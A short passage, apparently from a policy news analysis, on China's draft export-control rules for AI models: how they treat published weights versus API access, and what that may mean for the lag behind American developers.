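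The draft would exempt technology that a developer has already made public, so the rules would not apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. It would treat a restricted model as exported if someone abroad runs it on local machines, but not if foreigners use it through an API or website. A Chinese developer with a restricted model would therefore find it easier to sell access than to publish the weights. If many developers sold access instead, the lag would lengthen, and Chinese companies would gain the same control over foreign customers' agents that American closed developers have now.

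The final rules may be much milder. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and promises simplified licences for open-source exports. The effect on the lag would depend on how quickly the ministry grants these licences and whether it grants them for the strongest models. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later.
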